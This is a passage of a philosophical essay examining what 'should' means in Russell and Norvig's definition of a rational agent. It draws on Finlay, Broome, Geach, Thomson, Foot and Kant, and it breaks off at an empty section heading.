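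### Finlay's end-relational theory

In *Ought of order*, the philosopher Stephen Finlay argues for a simpler account. He thinks Kratzer was wrong to add the ordering source, at least for English normative words such as "ought", and he replaces it with an end. On his end-relational theory, "in order that e, it ought to be that p" means roughly that, given that e comes about, p is more likely than any relevant alternative. The predictive "ought" also concerns likelihood. "The taxi ought to be at the station by now" means that this is the most likely possibility on the evidence. An instrumental "ought" adds the supposition that someone reaches the end.

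What the taxi ought to do to catch the train should depend on which route would get it there, but the theory seems to make it depend on which route the taxi probably took. Finlay solves this by ignoring the taxi's habits and starting with all the options equally likely.

Suppose the taxi arrives in time on 90 per cent of trips by the ring road, 60 per cent by the main road and 30 per cent through the town centre. Over 300 trips, 100 by each route, it arrives in time on 90 + 60 + 30 = 180, and half of those are by the ring road. If we know only that the taxi arrived in time, the ring road is the most likely route, so the taxi ought to take the ring road to catch the train.

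With the taxi's real habits, the result could be different. If it goes through the centre on 240 trips and takes each of the other roads on 30, the punctual trips number 72 through the centre, 27 by the ring road and 18 by the main road. The centre would now be the likeliest route given success, although it is the worst way to catch a train. Equal starting probabilities remove this distortion. By Bayes' rule,

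P(route | in time) = P(in time | route) × P(route) / P(in time).

If P(route) is the same for every route, the likeliest route given success is also the route most likely to lead to success.

Finlay's basic analysis concerns an end that someone either reaches or doesn't, while a performance measure has degrees. Suppose one action is certain to score 60 and another has an even chance of scoring 100 or 0. The expected scores are 60 and 50, so a rational agent takes the first. But if the end is to score at least 80, the agent ought to take the second, because the first can't reach 80. The analysis matches the textbook definition if the end is to maximise the expected score. The "should" in the definition is then close to a tautology, since it means that to maximise the expected score, an agent ought to maximise the expected score. That is acceptable in a definition, but it can't show that the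 end is worth pursuing.

Finlay treats "good" in a similar way. According to a review of his book *Confusion of Tongues* in The Philosophers' Magazine, he takes "good" to mean, roughly, having properties that help to bring about the ends the speakers have in mind. Russell and Norvig's heading "Good behavior" would then mean behaviour that serves the end at hand, whatever that is.

### Moral "oughts" with no end attached

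Moral claims look like a problem for this theory. Someone who says that a taxi company ought not to endanger cyclists doesn't mention an end, and she won't take the claim back if the company replies that it doesn't care about cyclists. Advice about catching a train is different, since the adviser withdraws it once the passenger explains that she is only going to the station to buy a newspaper.

Finlay answers that the moral "ought" has the same meaning, but the speaker has left the end unstated. In this case the end might be that innocent people come to no harm. People normally leave an end unstated only when everyone present shares it, so a speaker who does this when her listeners plainly don't share the end is in effect demanding that they do. A parent does the same when he tells a child who has just thrown her dinner on the floor, "We don't throw food in this house." Where a community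 has an established morality, listeners can usually tell which end the speaker means.

Some moral claims, such as "innocent people ought not to suffer", concern things people value for their own sake. No further end is available, so the full sentence would be "in order that innocent people do not suffer, they ought not to suffer". Finlay accepts that this is a tautology. He thinks the speaker means to make a demand rather than convey information, and people often use tautologies this way, as when someone tells a friend "a deal is a deal" to hold them to a promise.

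Broome's example of a cheese-tasting raises an objection. A woman tells her friend, "You ought to try this one", because he would love it. She then admits that, as far as his health is concerned, he ought not to. He already knew both things and wants to know whether he ought to try it, taking both into account. Broome calls this the final "ought" and says it is the one people need when they decide what to do. Knowing only that he would love the cheese, or only that it is bad for him, does not make it rational to act.

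A taxi manager could ask the same sort of question. She knows that to save time the taxis ought to take the fast route, and that to protect cyclists they ought to take the slow one, but she wants to know which they ought to take. Finlay can sometimes answer by finding a further end, such as the long-term good of the city, by which to weigh the other two. If there is no further end, he accepts that there is no fact about what they ought to do, and that the manager simply has to decide. This is a serious drawback, because she seems to be asking a question that she could answer wrongly.

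Evers raises a related objection in *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*. It seems that someone ought to do something if and only if the balance of reasons favours it. Evers tries to explain the weight of reasons in terms of probability, as Finlay's theory suggests, and concludes that the resulting account can't explain this connection.

Finlay and Broome disagree about whether every "ought" is relative to a particular end or standard. Readers can interpret the textbook definition without settling this, because its "should" is relative on either view. Broome also recognises relative "oughts" and denies only that they are the central kind.

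### Four claims in one definition

Readers can take four "ought" claims from Russell and Norvig's definition. A claim is stated if the definition would be false without it, and presupposed if the definition assumes it. It is only suggested if a reader might infer it but could deny it and still accept the definition.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Given M, the agent ought to take the action with the highest expected score | Stated |
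| Expected value is the right way to handle risk | Presupposed |
| Designers ought to build agents like this | Only suggested |
| M is the measure that people ought to use | Only suggested |

Even in the stated claim, "should" adds little meaning. Russell and Norvig could have written that an agent is rational, relative to M, if it *selects* the action with the highest expected score, and the same agents would qualify. "Should" adds only that an agent that chooses otherwise falls short of the standard.

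The claim about risk is more substantial. Suppose the coast road would certainly save a passenger 20 minutes, while the motorway has an 80 per cent chance of saving 30 and otherwise saves nothing. A cautious passenger takes the coast road. Now suppose that both routes start at a bridge that has a 75 per cent chance of being closed, and that she saves nothing if it is. The coast road now has a 25 per cent chance of saving 20 minutes, and the motorway a 20 per cent chance of saving 30. She decides that both savings are unlikely and picks the motorway because it could save more time.

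No set of scores for the minutes saved can make both choices maximise the expected score. Let u be the score for saving 20 minutes and v the score for saving 30, with zero for saving nothing. The first choice requires u > 0.8v. The second requires 0.2v > 0.25u, which means u < 0.8v. If only the minutes saved count, her two choices are therefore irrational under Russell and Norvig's definition.

She violates independence, the principle that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not reverse someone's preference between them. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, note that people have argued about whether rationality requires this ever since von Neumann and Morgenstern put it forward in 1944. Of the four assumptions of expected utility theory they examine, they find that only transitivity can confidently be called a standard people should meet.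 Transitivity is the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They find no comparable support for completeness, which requires a ranking of every pair of options, or for continuity, which mainly makes the mathematics convenient. Continuity requires preferences so fine-grained that some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as a middling one.

Researchers already use this "ought" to correct people. Beck and Jahn describe a 2001 experiment in which Bleichrodt and colleagues asked participants to rank medical treatments. Some treatments would certainly add years to a patient's life, and others might either add years or kill the patient at once. The researchers modelled how the participants actually chose, then derived from that model an expected-utility model of how each participant *should* have ranked the treatments. Beck and Jahn complain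 that the researchers gave little explanation of why the second model was the right guide.

Designers can accept Russell and Norvig's definition and still refuse to build the agents it describes. A burglar's robot might be perfectly rational by the burglar's measure, but other people need not want it built. Russell and Norvig keep the definition in their fourth edition while arguing that designers should stop giving machines a fixed objective. The suggestion that designers ought to build such agents comes from the text around the definition, such as the 1995 remark that specifying what an agent ought to do provides a design for an ideal agent.

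The choice of the performance measure M is just as open, as the example of the windsurfing vacuum cleaner showed. A reader may still assume that the measure is a good one, because Russell and Norvig describe rational action as "the right thing" and their usual examples are clean floors and safe journeys.

### How the qualifier drops out

A reader who runs these claims together can reach a moral-sounding conclusion from the stated one alone:

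1. Relative to M, the taxi ought to take the fast route.
2. M is the taxi's performance measure.
3. Therefore, the taxi ought to take the fast route.

The third line is true but adds nothing if it is shorthand for the first, and it doesn't follow if it means that the taxi unconditionally ought to take the fast route.

The mistake is easier to see when two measures score the same taxi. On the earlier figures, the slow route became better once the penalty for a crash passed five million points. Suppose the company sets the penalty at one million and the city sets it at ten million. By the company's measure, the expected scores are −22 for the fast route and −26 for the slow one. By the city's, they are −40 and −35. The same argument now proves both that the taxi ought to take the fast route and that it ought to take the slow one. These claims contradict each other unless each is stated relative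 to its measure.

Finlay (2010), in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, discusses "detaching problems", in which someone accepts a conditional "ought" and its condition but can't assert the "ought" by itself. For example, if the passengers want to escape from the bank they have just robbed, the taxi ought to take the back streets. The passengers do want to escape, but it hardly follows that the taxi ought to take the back streets.

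Leaving out the qualifier is often harmless. People at a stable can call a jockey tall without misleading anyone, even if she is shorter than most of the spectators, because they all understand that she is tall for a jockey. Engineers in a design meeting can likewise say "the taxi should take the fast route" because everyone there knows which measure they mean. A journalist or a court that hears the same sentence later may not know. If Finlay is right about moral language, the sentence will also sound stronger to them, because listeners who can't identify a shared end tend to hear an unqualified "ought" as a demand.

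The word "rational" can hide the same step. *'Is' and 'Ought' and Rationality*, a forum post, suggests that, to a first approximation, an action is rational if and only if one ought to take it. Many people use the word this way. In the textbook, however, an action is rational if it has the highest expected score on M. Anyone who combines the textbook's "rational" with the forum post's "ought" has dropped the qualifier without noticing.

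Broome recommends keeping "ought" for the final sense and using "requires" for the relative ones. The first line of the argument would then be "M requires the taxi to take the fast route". Hardly anyone would infer from this alone that the taxi ought to take it, because the obvious question is why anyone should care what M requires.

### The machine's standard and the engineer's duty

An "ought" about the taxi can also be confused with an "ought" about the people who built it. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda distinguished what ought to be from what someone ought to do. In *On the Semantics of the Ought-To-Do* (1972), he argued that standard deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, deals only with the first, and he developed a different system for the second.

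Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, illustrates the distinction with Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance, and needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there is any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if he asks a friend what he ought to do, "win the lottery" is useless advice, because he can't choose to win and nobody could hold him accountable for losing. According to Schroeder, the "ought" that applies to a person's choices implies that the person is able to do the thing and can be held accountable for not doing it. Schroeder adds that this "ought" bears directly on advice, settles what to do and is closely connected with obligation.

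The grammar of a sentence doesn't show which kind of "ought" the speaker means. In both "Larry ought to win the lottery" and "Larry ought to see a doctor", the subject is a person and the verb is something he might do. "A rational agent should select the best action" has the same form, which doesn't show that the agent has a duty.

Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One Ought Too Many*, deny that these uses require two meanings of "ought". They argue that the word always compares a state of affairs with a set of relevant alternatives, and that the readings differ because the alternatives differ. They still accept that the readings differ. The fact that it would be best for Larry to win doesn't directly imply anything about what anyone has most reason to do, or even that Larry should buy a ticket, since he would almost certainly lose.

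The fast and slow routes show the same gap. The best outcome is a quick trip with no crash, so it ought to be that the taxi takes the fast route and arrives safely. It doesn't follow that taking the fast route is what the taxi ought to do, because the taxi can choose its route but not whether it arrives safely. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, therefore rejects the view that what an agent ought to do is what it ought to be that the agent does. His alternative draws on dominance in decision theory, where one action dominates another if it does at least as well however things turn out, and sometimes better. Neither route dominates the other, because the fast route does better if neither would lead to a crash, and the slow route does better if only the fast one would. Russell and Norvig's definition settles such cases by adding probabilities.

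The performance measure sets a standard for how a machine's behaviour ought to be, whereas the engineer's duty concerns what she ought to do, including which measure she ought to write. When regulators say that every robot taxi ought to leave room for cyclists, they usually want somebody to act, but their sentence leaves open whether that person is the designer, the operator or an inspector. Castañeda (1967), in *Actions, imperatives, and obligations*, examined similar sentences, such as "Every car ought to be licensed", which amount to claims that certain people ought to do certain things.

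A taxi can do what it ought to do by its performance measure even when its engineer morally ought to have written a different one. For example, if she left cyclists out of the measure, the taxi may achieve the highest possible expected score while passing dangerously close to them.

The reverse can happen too. Vaesen points out that an old car which won't start is malfunctioning, even if its designer did everything anyone could reasonably expect, because all cars' parts eventually wear out. He concludes that a judgement about a machine doesn't always translate into a judgement about its maker. A robot taxi with worn brakes no longer stops as it ought to, and this may be nobody's fault. But if the operator knows about the brakes, he ought to take the taxi off the road.

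## Purpose, function and being good of one's kind

A robot taxi with worn brakes no longer stops as it ought to, because brakes are for stopping. This judgement doesn't depend on what the owner wants or what morality requires. People judge watches, kidneys and lifeguards in the same way. They assume that a thing with a purpose ought to fulfil it, and call it good if it does. A designed agent has a purpose too, so someone might argue that an agent which maximises its performance measure is a good agent and does what it ought to do. Philosophers have tried since antiquity to derive moral claims from claims like this.

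### Aristotle's function argument

The best-known attempt is in the first book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle wants to know what a good human life consists in, and he looks for the answer in the human function (*ergon*, a thing's characteristic work). In outline, he argues:

1. The good of anything that has a function lies in performing that function well. For a flute player, as a flute player, it lies in playing well.
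2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be odd if human beings had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and other animals also perceive, which leaves activity guided by reason.
4. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtues, or excellences, that belong to it.
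5. Therefore the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

If the argument works, facts about what human beings are settle how they should live. But a shoemaker has a function because people need shoes, and an eye has one because the body needs to see. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), points out that a spleen has a role as part of a larger system, whereas a human being is not part of an organic whole. The third step is also doubtful, since only human beings forge banknotes and nobody thinks forgery is their function.

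"The good of" a thing is also ambiguous. It can mean what makes the thing good of its kind or what is good for it. A hen that lays 300 eggs a year is a good laying hen, but her life may be miserable.

The second step poses no problem for a robot vacuum cleaner, since somebody built it to clean floors. It is less clear that "good" in "a good vacuum cleaner" has much to do with "good" in "a good person".

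### Geach on "good"

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach took up this question by distinguishing two kinds of adjective. "Red" is predicative, because "x is a red car" splits into "x is red" and "x is a car". If one person can see only that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend can see only that it is a car, together they can conclude that it is a red car. "Big" is attributive, because it can't be separated from its noun in this way. A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal.

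Geach argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, meaning that something is only ever a good or bad so-and-so, even when the speaker leaves the noun out. Two observers could not discover that a distant object is a good car by combining one's finding that it is good with the other's finding that it is a car.

Geach argues that "good" can keep the same meaning from noun to noun even though the standard changes. He compares it with "the square of". The square of 2 is double 2 and the square of 3 is triple 3, yet "the square of" means the same in both cases. Likewise, "good" sets one standard for a knife and another for a stomach. Geach thinks that calling something a good knife simply describes it, and that the description doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A person who doesn't care about cricket can still say what makes a good batting wicket, and someone who calls a man a good burglar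 or a good cut-throat is not commending him.

Something that is both an A and a B can therefore be a good A without being a good B. In Geach's example, a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act. A father who quickly checkmates his upset seven-year-old has played well but may have behaved badly. Likewise, a designed agent's action can be the best available by its performance measure without being good by any other standard.

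Pigden agrees that "good" is often attributive but denies that it always is. His counterexample is a nuclear missile, which someone can consider both excellent as a missile and evil. By "evil" she doesn't mean that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon, since it is very good at what it does. Nor can she mean that it is a bad artefact, because "artefact" sets either no standard or one of efficiency, which the missile meets.

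Knowles (2022), in *Geach's "Good" and "Bad", Attributive After All*, replies that "the missile is bad" has no clear meaning until the context supplies a noun, such as "weapon" or "peacekeeper". This seems wrong, because people who call nuclear missiles evil understand each other well enough, and "weapon" gives the opposite of the verdict they intend. But the dispute does not matter here, because neither Pigden nor Geach thinks that being a good missile makes something good in any further way.

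### Hare's reply

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare answered Geach in 1957. According to Knowles, Hare accepted that "good" is attributive but objected to the claim that it is primarily descriptive. He divided nouns into functional and non-functional words. Understanding a functional word requires knowing what the thing is for. A hygrometer is an instrument for measuring humidity, so "good hygrometer" describes one that measures humidity well. "Man" is non-functional and contains no such standard. On Hare's view, someone who says "he is a good man" is mainly commending him, by a standard that does not come from the noun.

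According to Pigden, Hare's second argument drew on Geach's remark that people who want an A normally choose one they think good. Hare thought that if "good" guides choice so reliably, it must do more than describe.

Pigden defends Geach on the second point by defining "a good X" as one that meets the requirements on Xs to a high or satisfactory degree. The phrase is then descriptive, but it guides choice whenever the chooser shares those requirements. Most people who buy bread knives want to cut bread, so they choose good ones. A shopper with little money may prefer a bad, cheap knife, and Pigden adds that a bad bread knife might make a better murder weapon.

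This definition doesn't answer Hare's first argument, because it leaves open what is required of a human being and who requires it. Geach admits that getting from "man" to "good man" is harder than getting from "knife" to "good knife". He answers that everyone has to choose how to act, so calling a human act good should matter to everybody, whereas calling a tennis stroke good matters only to people who want to play tennis. But a burglar also has to choose how to act, and he wants an act that gets him the silver, so the need to choose doesn't show that everybody wants to choose by the same standard.

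Knowles suggests that a good man is one who conducts his affairs morally, and that this makes "man" a functional word after all. But this only adds a moral standard to the word's meaning, and Hare could still ask where that standard came from.

### Hume's gap and the sea-captain

Hare's question is a version of a much older one. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually conclude that factual premises alone never entail what anyone ought to do. The philosopher Julius Kovesi suspects that people hold on to this division between "is" and "ought" partly out of habit, assuming whenever one argument for it fails that there must be another.

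Alasdair MacIntyre offered a counterexample in *After Virtue* (1981), and credited it to the logician Arthur Prior:

1. He is a sea-captain.
2. Therefore, he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do.

The first line is a plain fact, the second contains "ought", and the inference is valid. But the captain can't learn from the second line what to do. It states only that if there is something every sea-captain ought to do, then he ought to do it. Writing C for "is a sea-captain", a for this man, and O(x, φ) for "x ought to do φ", the inference is:

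C(a), therefore for every φ: if O(x, φ) for every x such that C(x), then O(a, φ).

This is valid whatever C stands for. From "he is left-handed" it follows just as well that he ought to do whatever every left-handed person ought to do, which may be nothing in particular. To reach a definite instruction, the argument needs two more lines:

3. A sea-captain ought to get his passengers off a sinking ship before he leaves it.
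4. Therefore, he ought to get his passengers off a sinking ship before he leaves it.

Line 3 introduces the standard, and the "ought" in line 4 can be no stronger than the one in line 3. If line 3 is a claim about what the job requires, line 4 is a claim about what the job requires of him. If line 3 is a moral claim, line 4 is one too, but then the argument starts from a moral premise and doesn't cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

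If a man is the captain of a slave ship, it follows that he ought, by the standards of the slave trade, to keep his captives from escaping. But morally he ought to let them go.

MacIntyre has a better example. If a watch is grossly inaccurate and too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. No further premise seems necessary, because nobody understands "watch" without knowing what watches are for. The word "watch" in the factual premise already supplies the standard. If Hume's gap is meant to rule out every evaluative conclusion from factual premises, MacIntyre has a counterexample. But nothing follows about what anyone should do. A collector may treasure the watch because a famous explorer carried it, and she needn't care that it loses an hour a day.

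MacIntyre argues more broadly that "man" was a functional word in the Aristotelian tradition, like "watch" or "farmer", and that modern philosophers thought the gap between "is" and "ought" was unbridgeable because they had given up the idea that human beings have a function. Pigden replies that a person can understand what human beings are without knowing that they are supposed to do anything.

"Father" seems to be halfway between "farmer" and "man", and the philosopher Philippa Foot argued in a 1961 article that it contains a standard. If the speakers of some language had a word for male parents and called a man a good one for eagerly sacrificing his children to a god, Foot thought, their word could not mean "father". Pigden disagrees. Scholars translate the Latin *pater* as "father", although the Romans allowed fathers to execute their children or sell them into slavery. A dog can also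 be a father, and it would be absurd to call him a bad one for ignoring his puppies. Pigden concludes that people's beliefs about what male parents ought to do come first and give the role its standard. If he is right, a philosopher who looks for a moral standard in the meaning of the word will find only people's existing moral beliefs.

### Thomson's toaster

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the idea of a built-in standard at length in *Normativity* (2008). She argues that normative thought extends well beyond morality. It includes evaluative judgements, such as that something is a good umbrella, and directive judgements, such as that a toaster should toast evenly or that Edward ought to get a haircut.

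James Lenman explains Thomson's central idea in *Thomson on Goodness* (Metafísica y Persona, 2018). A kind K is goodness-fixing if there is such a thing as being good as a K. Umbrellas, carving knives and lawnmowers are goodness-fixing kinds, but pebbles aren't. A pebble can be good for skimming across a lake, but not good simply as a pebble. A toaster ought to toast evenly because one that burns one side of the bread and leaves the other white is a defective toaster. This explanation doesn't refer to the user's wishes or imply that the toaster has duties.

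By this test, Russell and Norvig's "agent" is more like "pebble" than "toaster", because we can't work out from its meaning what a good agent does. Their definition covers people, robots and pocket calculators, which have no common purpose. This helps explain why their definition of a rational agent needs a performance measure, which supplies a standard that the meaning of "agent" doesn't include.

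Thomson also applies her account to living things. Guide dogs and beefsteak tomatoes are easy cases, because people raise them for a purpose. She suggests that a good tiger is well grown and physically fit. Lenman is not sure that tigers are any more like lawnmowers, which have a purpose, than pebbles are. He accepts that a zookeeper has reason to prefer a healthy tiger, but he takes this to be a fact about zookeepers, and he sees no reason to praise a healthy smallpox virus.

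Human beings are the hardest case. According to MIT News, philosophers at a conference on the book debated whether calling a person "good" is the same as calling a toaster "good". Thomson holds that being good as a human being consists in acting morally well, because human beings, unlike tigers, can act morally well or badly. Lenman calls this an enormous step and doubts that the conclusion follows. Human beings, unlike tigers, can also play the piano well or badly, but a person who plays badly is not a worse human being, so the capacity for moral action can't by itself make morality the standard for the kind.

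Thomson's main target is consequentialism, which ranks whole states of affairs from better to worse. She thinks the kind "state of affairs", like the kind "pebble", provides no standard for being good of that kind, so the ranking makes no sense. Geach had made a similar point about events. He thought Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but that it made no sense to ask whether it was a good event.

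A performance measure also ranks sequences of states of affairs by how "desirable" they are. Thomson's argument challenges the claim that the highest-scoring sequence is simply the best. It does not undermine a measure that counts clean squares, because that measure specifies the respect in which one sequence is better than another.

Lenman thinks Thomson goes too far. He wants to say that when two good people are happily married, their happiness is a good thing, and not merely good for them. He may well be right, since people say such things all the time. But if some histories of the world really are better than others, a designer can rank them wrongly, and no one can detect her mistake from the score alone.

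### What a device ought to do, and who has a reason

When an engineer says that a device ought to do something, she might mean that the device falls short of a standard if it doesn't, or that somebody has a reason to act. Krist Vaesen and Maarten Franssen, two philosophers of technology, analyse artefacts in these two ways.

Vaesen treats the claim as a conditional. If a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to output eleven when given seven and four. Likewise, he says, if someone is to count as rational, given their beliefs and desires, they ought to act in a certain way. The wording needs a small correction because, as Vaesen accepts, a machine that outputs twelve may still be a bad or broken adder. The condition should be that the machine works as an adder should.

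The condition needn't concern the device's function. For example, a sheet of A4 paper ought to measure 210 by 297 millimetres, and a car ought to pass certain crash tests and comply with emission limits if it is to be marketable. Some of the standards for a robot taxi therefore come from regulators, who may set them without knowing its performance measure.

On Vaesen's account, a claim about an artefact can be true without giving anyone a reason to do anything. Some philosophers think such claims are not normative. Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy explain every norm by reasons for action, which only people can have. According to Vaesen, Dancy thinks "a knife ought to be sharp" is normative only if it counts in favour of some action, for instance by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives.

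Vaesen objects that this conflicts with how people use the word "norm". Standards institutes publish norms for products as well as for the conduct of engineers, and a customer who tests a car is judging the car, not its designer. He is right about the practice, but it shows only that people apply standards to artefacts. He says that whether those standards are genuinely normative is of minor importance and can wait for a complete theory. But anyone who wants to know whether a robot's "ought" binds anybody needs to answer that question first.

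Franssen's *The Normativity of Artefacts* (2006) applies Dancy's view to artefacts. "This is a good drill" means that a user who wants the kind of result drills produce has a reason to use it, and "This drill is malfunctioning" means that such a user has a reason not to. On this analysis, the claims are normative because they give people reasons.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Vaesen explains how a clock in a locked, empty house can fail to do what it ought to do, and Franssen explains why that failure would matter to someone who went in to check the time. The clock itself has no reason to be accurate on either account.

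### An assassin, a thumbscrew and an unwanted vacuum cleaner

A good assassin kills the right person quickly and leaves no trace. Pigden notes that the requirements for antisocial roles such as hit man usually come from sectional interests, here those of the people who hire killers. By their standard, an assassin ought to strike when her victim is alone. A client who wants a rival dead has a reason, relative to that end, to hire a good assassin instead of a clumsy one. The rival has reason to hope she is clumsy, since her skill makes things worse for him. Her skill is also no reason for anyone to want the killing done.

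An assassin can give up her job, but a thumbscrew is an instrument of torture, and its purpose is just as bad. A thumbscrew ought to cause great pain at a slight turn of the screw, and it ought not to jam, in the same sense that a toaster ought to toast evenly. But a decent engineer who learned that a thumbscrew was jamming would have no reason to repair it and a good reason to leave it alone.

Lenman distinguishes a good specimen of a kind from a good member of it. A well-preserved thumbscrew whose screw has seized could be a good specimen but a bad thumbscrew. A museum curator might still be pleased to have it, for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it would work.

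There is nothing wrong with the purpose of a vacuum cleaner. Suppose one runs on a timer every morning and perfectly cleans the floors of an empty house that a builder will demolish on Monday. By Thomson's account it is a good vacuum cleaner, and by Vaesen's it does what it ought to do. Franssen could add that anybody who wanted these floors clean would have a reason to use it, but nobody wants them clean.

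Suppose that the police have sealed the house because the dust may contain evidence of a murder. The machine behaves as before and is still a good vacuum cleaner, but a detective now has a strong reason to unplug it. In an ordinary home, somebody would have a reason to switch it on. The machine meets the standard of its kind equally well in all three houses, so the difference in people's reasons must come from whether anyone there has reason to want clean floors.

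Perhaps the purpose of a vacuum cleaner is to clean floors for people who want them clean, in which case the machine in the sealed house no longer fulfills it. The thumbscrew would still fulfill its purpose under a similar description, because the torturer wants exactly what it does.

### Foot's natural standard

An Aristotelian can accept all of this about tools and roles and still deny that it applies to human beings. Foot developed this position in *Natural Goodness* (2001), arguing that living things have standards that nobody gave them. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective, whatever gardeners want. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too, and so is a honeybee that finds nectar but doesn't perform the dance that directs other bees to it. These standards come from the way each species lives, including how its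 members feed, protect themselves and raise their young.

Human beings live by cooperating, which they could not do if nobody could rely on a promise. Foot therefore thinks that a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a natural defect, much as the lazy wolf does. She considers this defect moral because it is in his will.

If Foot is right, the case of the assassin can be resolved. On her view, a good assassin is a bad human being, and the standard for human beings takes priority because the assassin can give up her job but can't stop being human. Foot also doesn't need the second step of Aristotle's argument as critics usually read it, because a species can have a characteristic way of life without having a user or a maker.

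According to *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary on the website Moral Apologetics, Foot's late work and R. M. Hare's differ, among other things, on whether facts about a way of life can support moral conclusions. Foot held that conclusions about moral goodness can be deduced from facts about human nature, and R. M. Hare denied this. John Hare, the philosopher whose book the summary discusses, also denies it.

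Pigden argued against this kind of project a decade before Foot's book appeared. He argues that violence and aggression come as easily to human beings as love and cooperation, and that tyrants often enjoy their lives. If the natural standard rules out only behaviour that would quickly destroy whoever engages in it, such as biting everyone he meets, it is too weak, since "Even Stalin complied with this." Pigden asks for requirements that are reasonably specific, rationally binding or at least highly persuasive, and morally credible, and he thinks modern Aristotelians have produced none.

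Foot can answer part of this, because her standard concerns what members of a species need, not what they commonly do, so the frequency of human violence doesn't count against it. But some species need things that look cruel. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the females ready to breed sooner. A male that spared them might be defective by the standard of his species. Even if humans had evolved to reproduce this way, it would be hard to believe that a stepfather ought to kill his wife's children. Foot would have to explain why the natural standard for humans has moral authority when the one for lions has none.

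Even if Foot could, her account would not support a moral reading of the rational-agent model. A vacuum cleaner has no species or way of life, and it doesn't need anything in the way an oak needs water. On her view, the moral standard applies to people because they are human, so a machine that behaved perfectly by its designer's standard would neither meet nor fail the moral one.

### The purpose of a designed agent

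An engineer who says that her cleaning robot does what it most ought to do for its purpose is claiming more than that the robot is rational in the textbook sense. The cleaner that kept dumping its dirt was rational when the measure was dirt collected, but it was a bad vacuum cleaner, because vacuum cleaners are for making floors clean. A designer can choose any measure, but choosing a bad one doesn't change what a vacuum cleaner is for. The engineer's claim is true only if the measure fits the robot's purpose and the robot does well by that measure.

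If a cleaning robot is a good one of its kind, a customer who wants clean floors has a reason to prefer it to a worse one, provided the price is the same and nothing else counts against it. A technician who finds the robot leaving dust behind has found a fault in it.

The customer's reason depends on her wanting clean floors, and the robot's excellence can't make her want them or show that she should. The word "most" doesn't help either, because it only places the robot at the top of a scale, and the best thumbscrew is also at the top of one.

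In an earlier article, *The Right and the Good* (1997), Thomson proposed a test for moral virtues that shows what is missing. As Lenman describes it, a trait is a moral virtue if it is good for us that the people around us have it, whatever else is true of them. Justice and generosity pass this test, but cleverness fails because it is bad for Londoners that Professor Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, is so clever. Courage and industry also fail, since they make a villain a worse neighbour.

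By this test, skill at maximising a performance measure is in the same category as cleverness. It can help or harm the people nearby, depending on whether the measure rewards careful surgery or burglary. If an engineer improved planning software used by both a surgical robot and a burglar's robot, each robot would become better at what it is for, and the burglar's neighbours would be worse off.

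## Whether anyone has reason to be rational

A burglar who chooses effective means of stealing silver, such as bringing a van to carry it, seems to get something right, even though planning well makes him more dangerous. If everyone has reason to be rational, whatever their ends, then he ought to bring the van in a stronger sense than the one in which a thumbscrew ought not to jam. The "should" in Russell and Norvig's definition might then be stronger too, since it concerns the best way to get a high score.

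### Kant's doctor and poisoner

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant used the term "hypothetical imperative" for an instruction that depends on an end, such as "if you want the silver, bring a van". A categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want, and Kant thought moral requirements are categorical. He held that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing someone are equally good in so far as each achieves its purpose. He also thought that anyone who wills an end wills the necessary means within his power, as far as reason governs him.

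Someone who intends to poison a person but can't be bothered to buy the poison has made some kind of mistake, but it is less clear that he ought to have bought it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Niko Kolodny and John Brunero distinguish two questions someone might have in mind when asking what it would be rational to do. They might be asking what would make a person's beliefs, intentions and actions fit together, or what the person has reason to do.

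What it is rational for someone to do can differ from what they have reason to do. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Adding tonic and drinking the mixture would fit his aims and beliefs, but if reasons depend on the facts, he has no reason to do it. A madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button to start one also acts in line with his aims and beliefs. Whether he has a reason to press it depends on whether reasons come from people's desires or from what is worth wanting.

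### Creating a reason by intending something

The coherence of a plan might still give its owner a reason to carry it out. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates the difficulty with someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt for her money. In terms of intentions, the argument is:

1. If someone intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, rationality requires him to intend that means.
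2. If rationality requires something of someone, he ought to do it.
3. The nephew intends to kill his aunt and believes that he must buy cyanide to do so.
4. Therefore he ought to intend to buy cyanide.

The conclusion is false, and the third line only describes the case, so at least one of the first two lines must be wrong. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, because the nephew would be creating a reason from his intention alone. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that a murderer can give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making her death his goal.

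One might reply that the nephew has only *some* reason to buy the cyanide, and that much stronger reasons outweigh it. Jonathan Way's survey *The Normativity of Rationality* gives two objections. First, many people think the nephew has no reason at all to buy it. Second, if there were only some reason to be coherent, incoherence wouldn't always be a mistake, since people are often right to act against outweighed reasons, as when a woman misses a good film to visit a friend in hospital.

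### Broome's wide-scope answer

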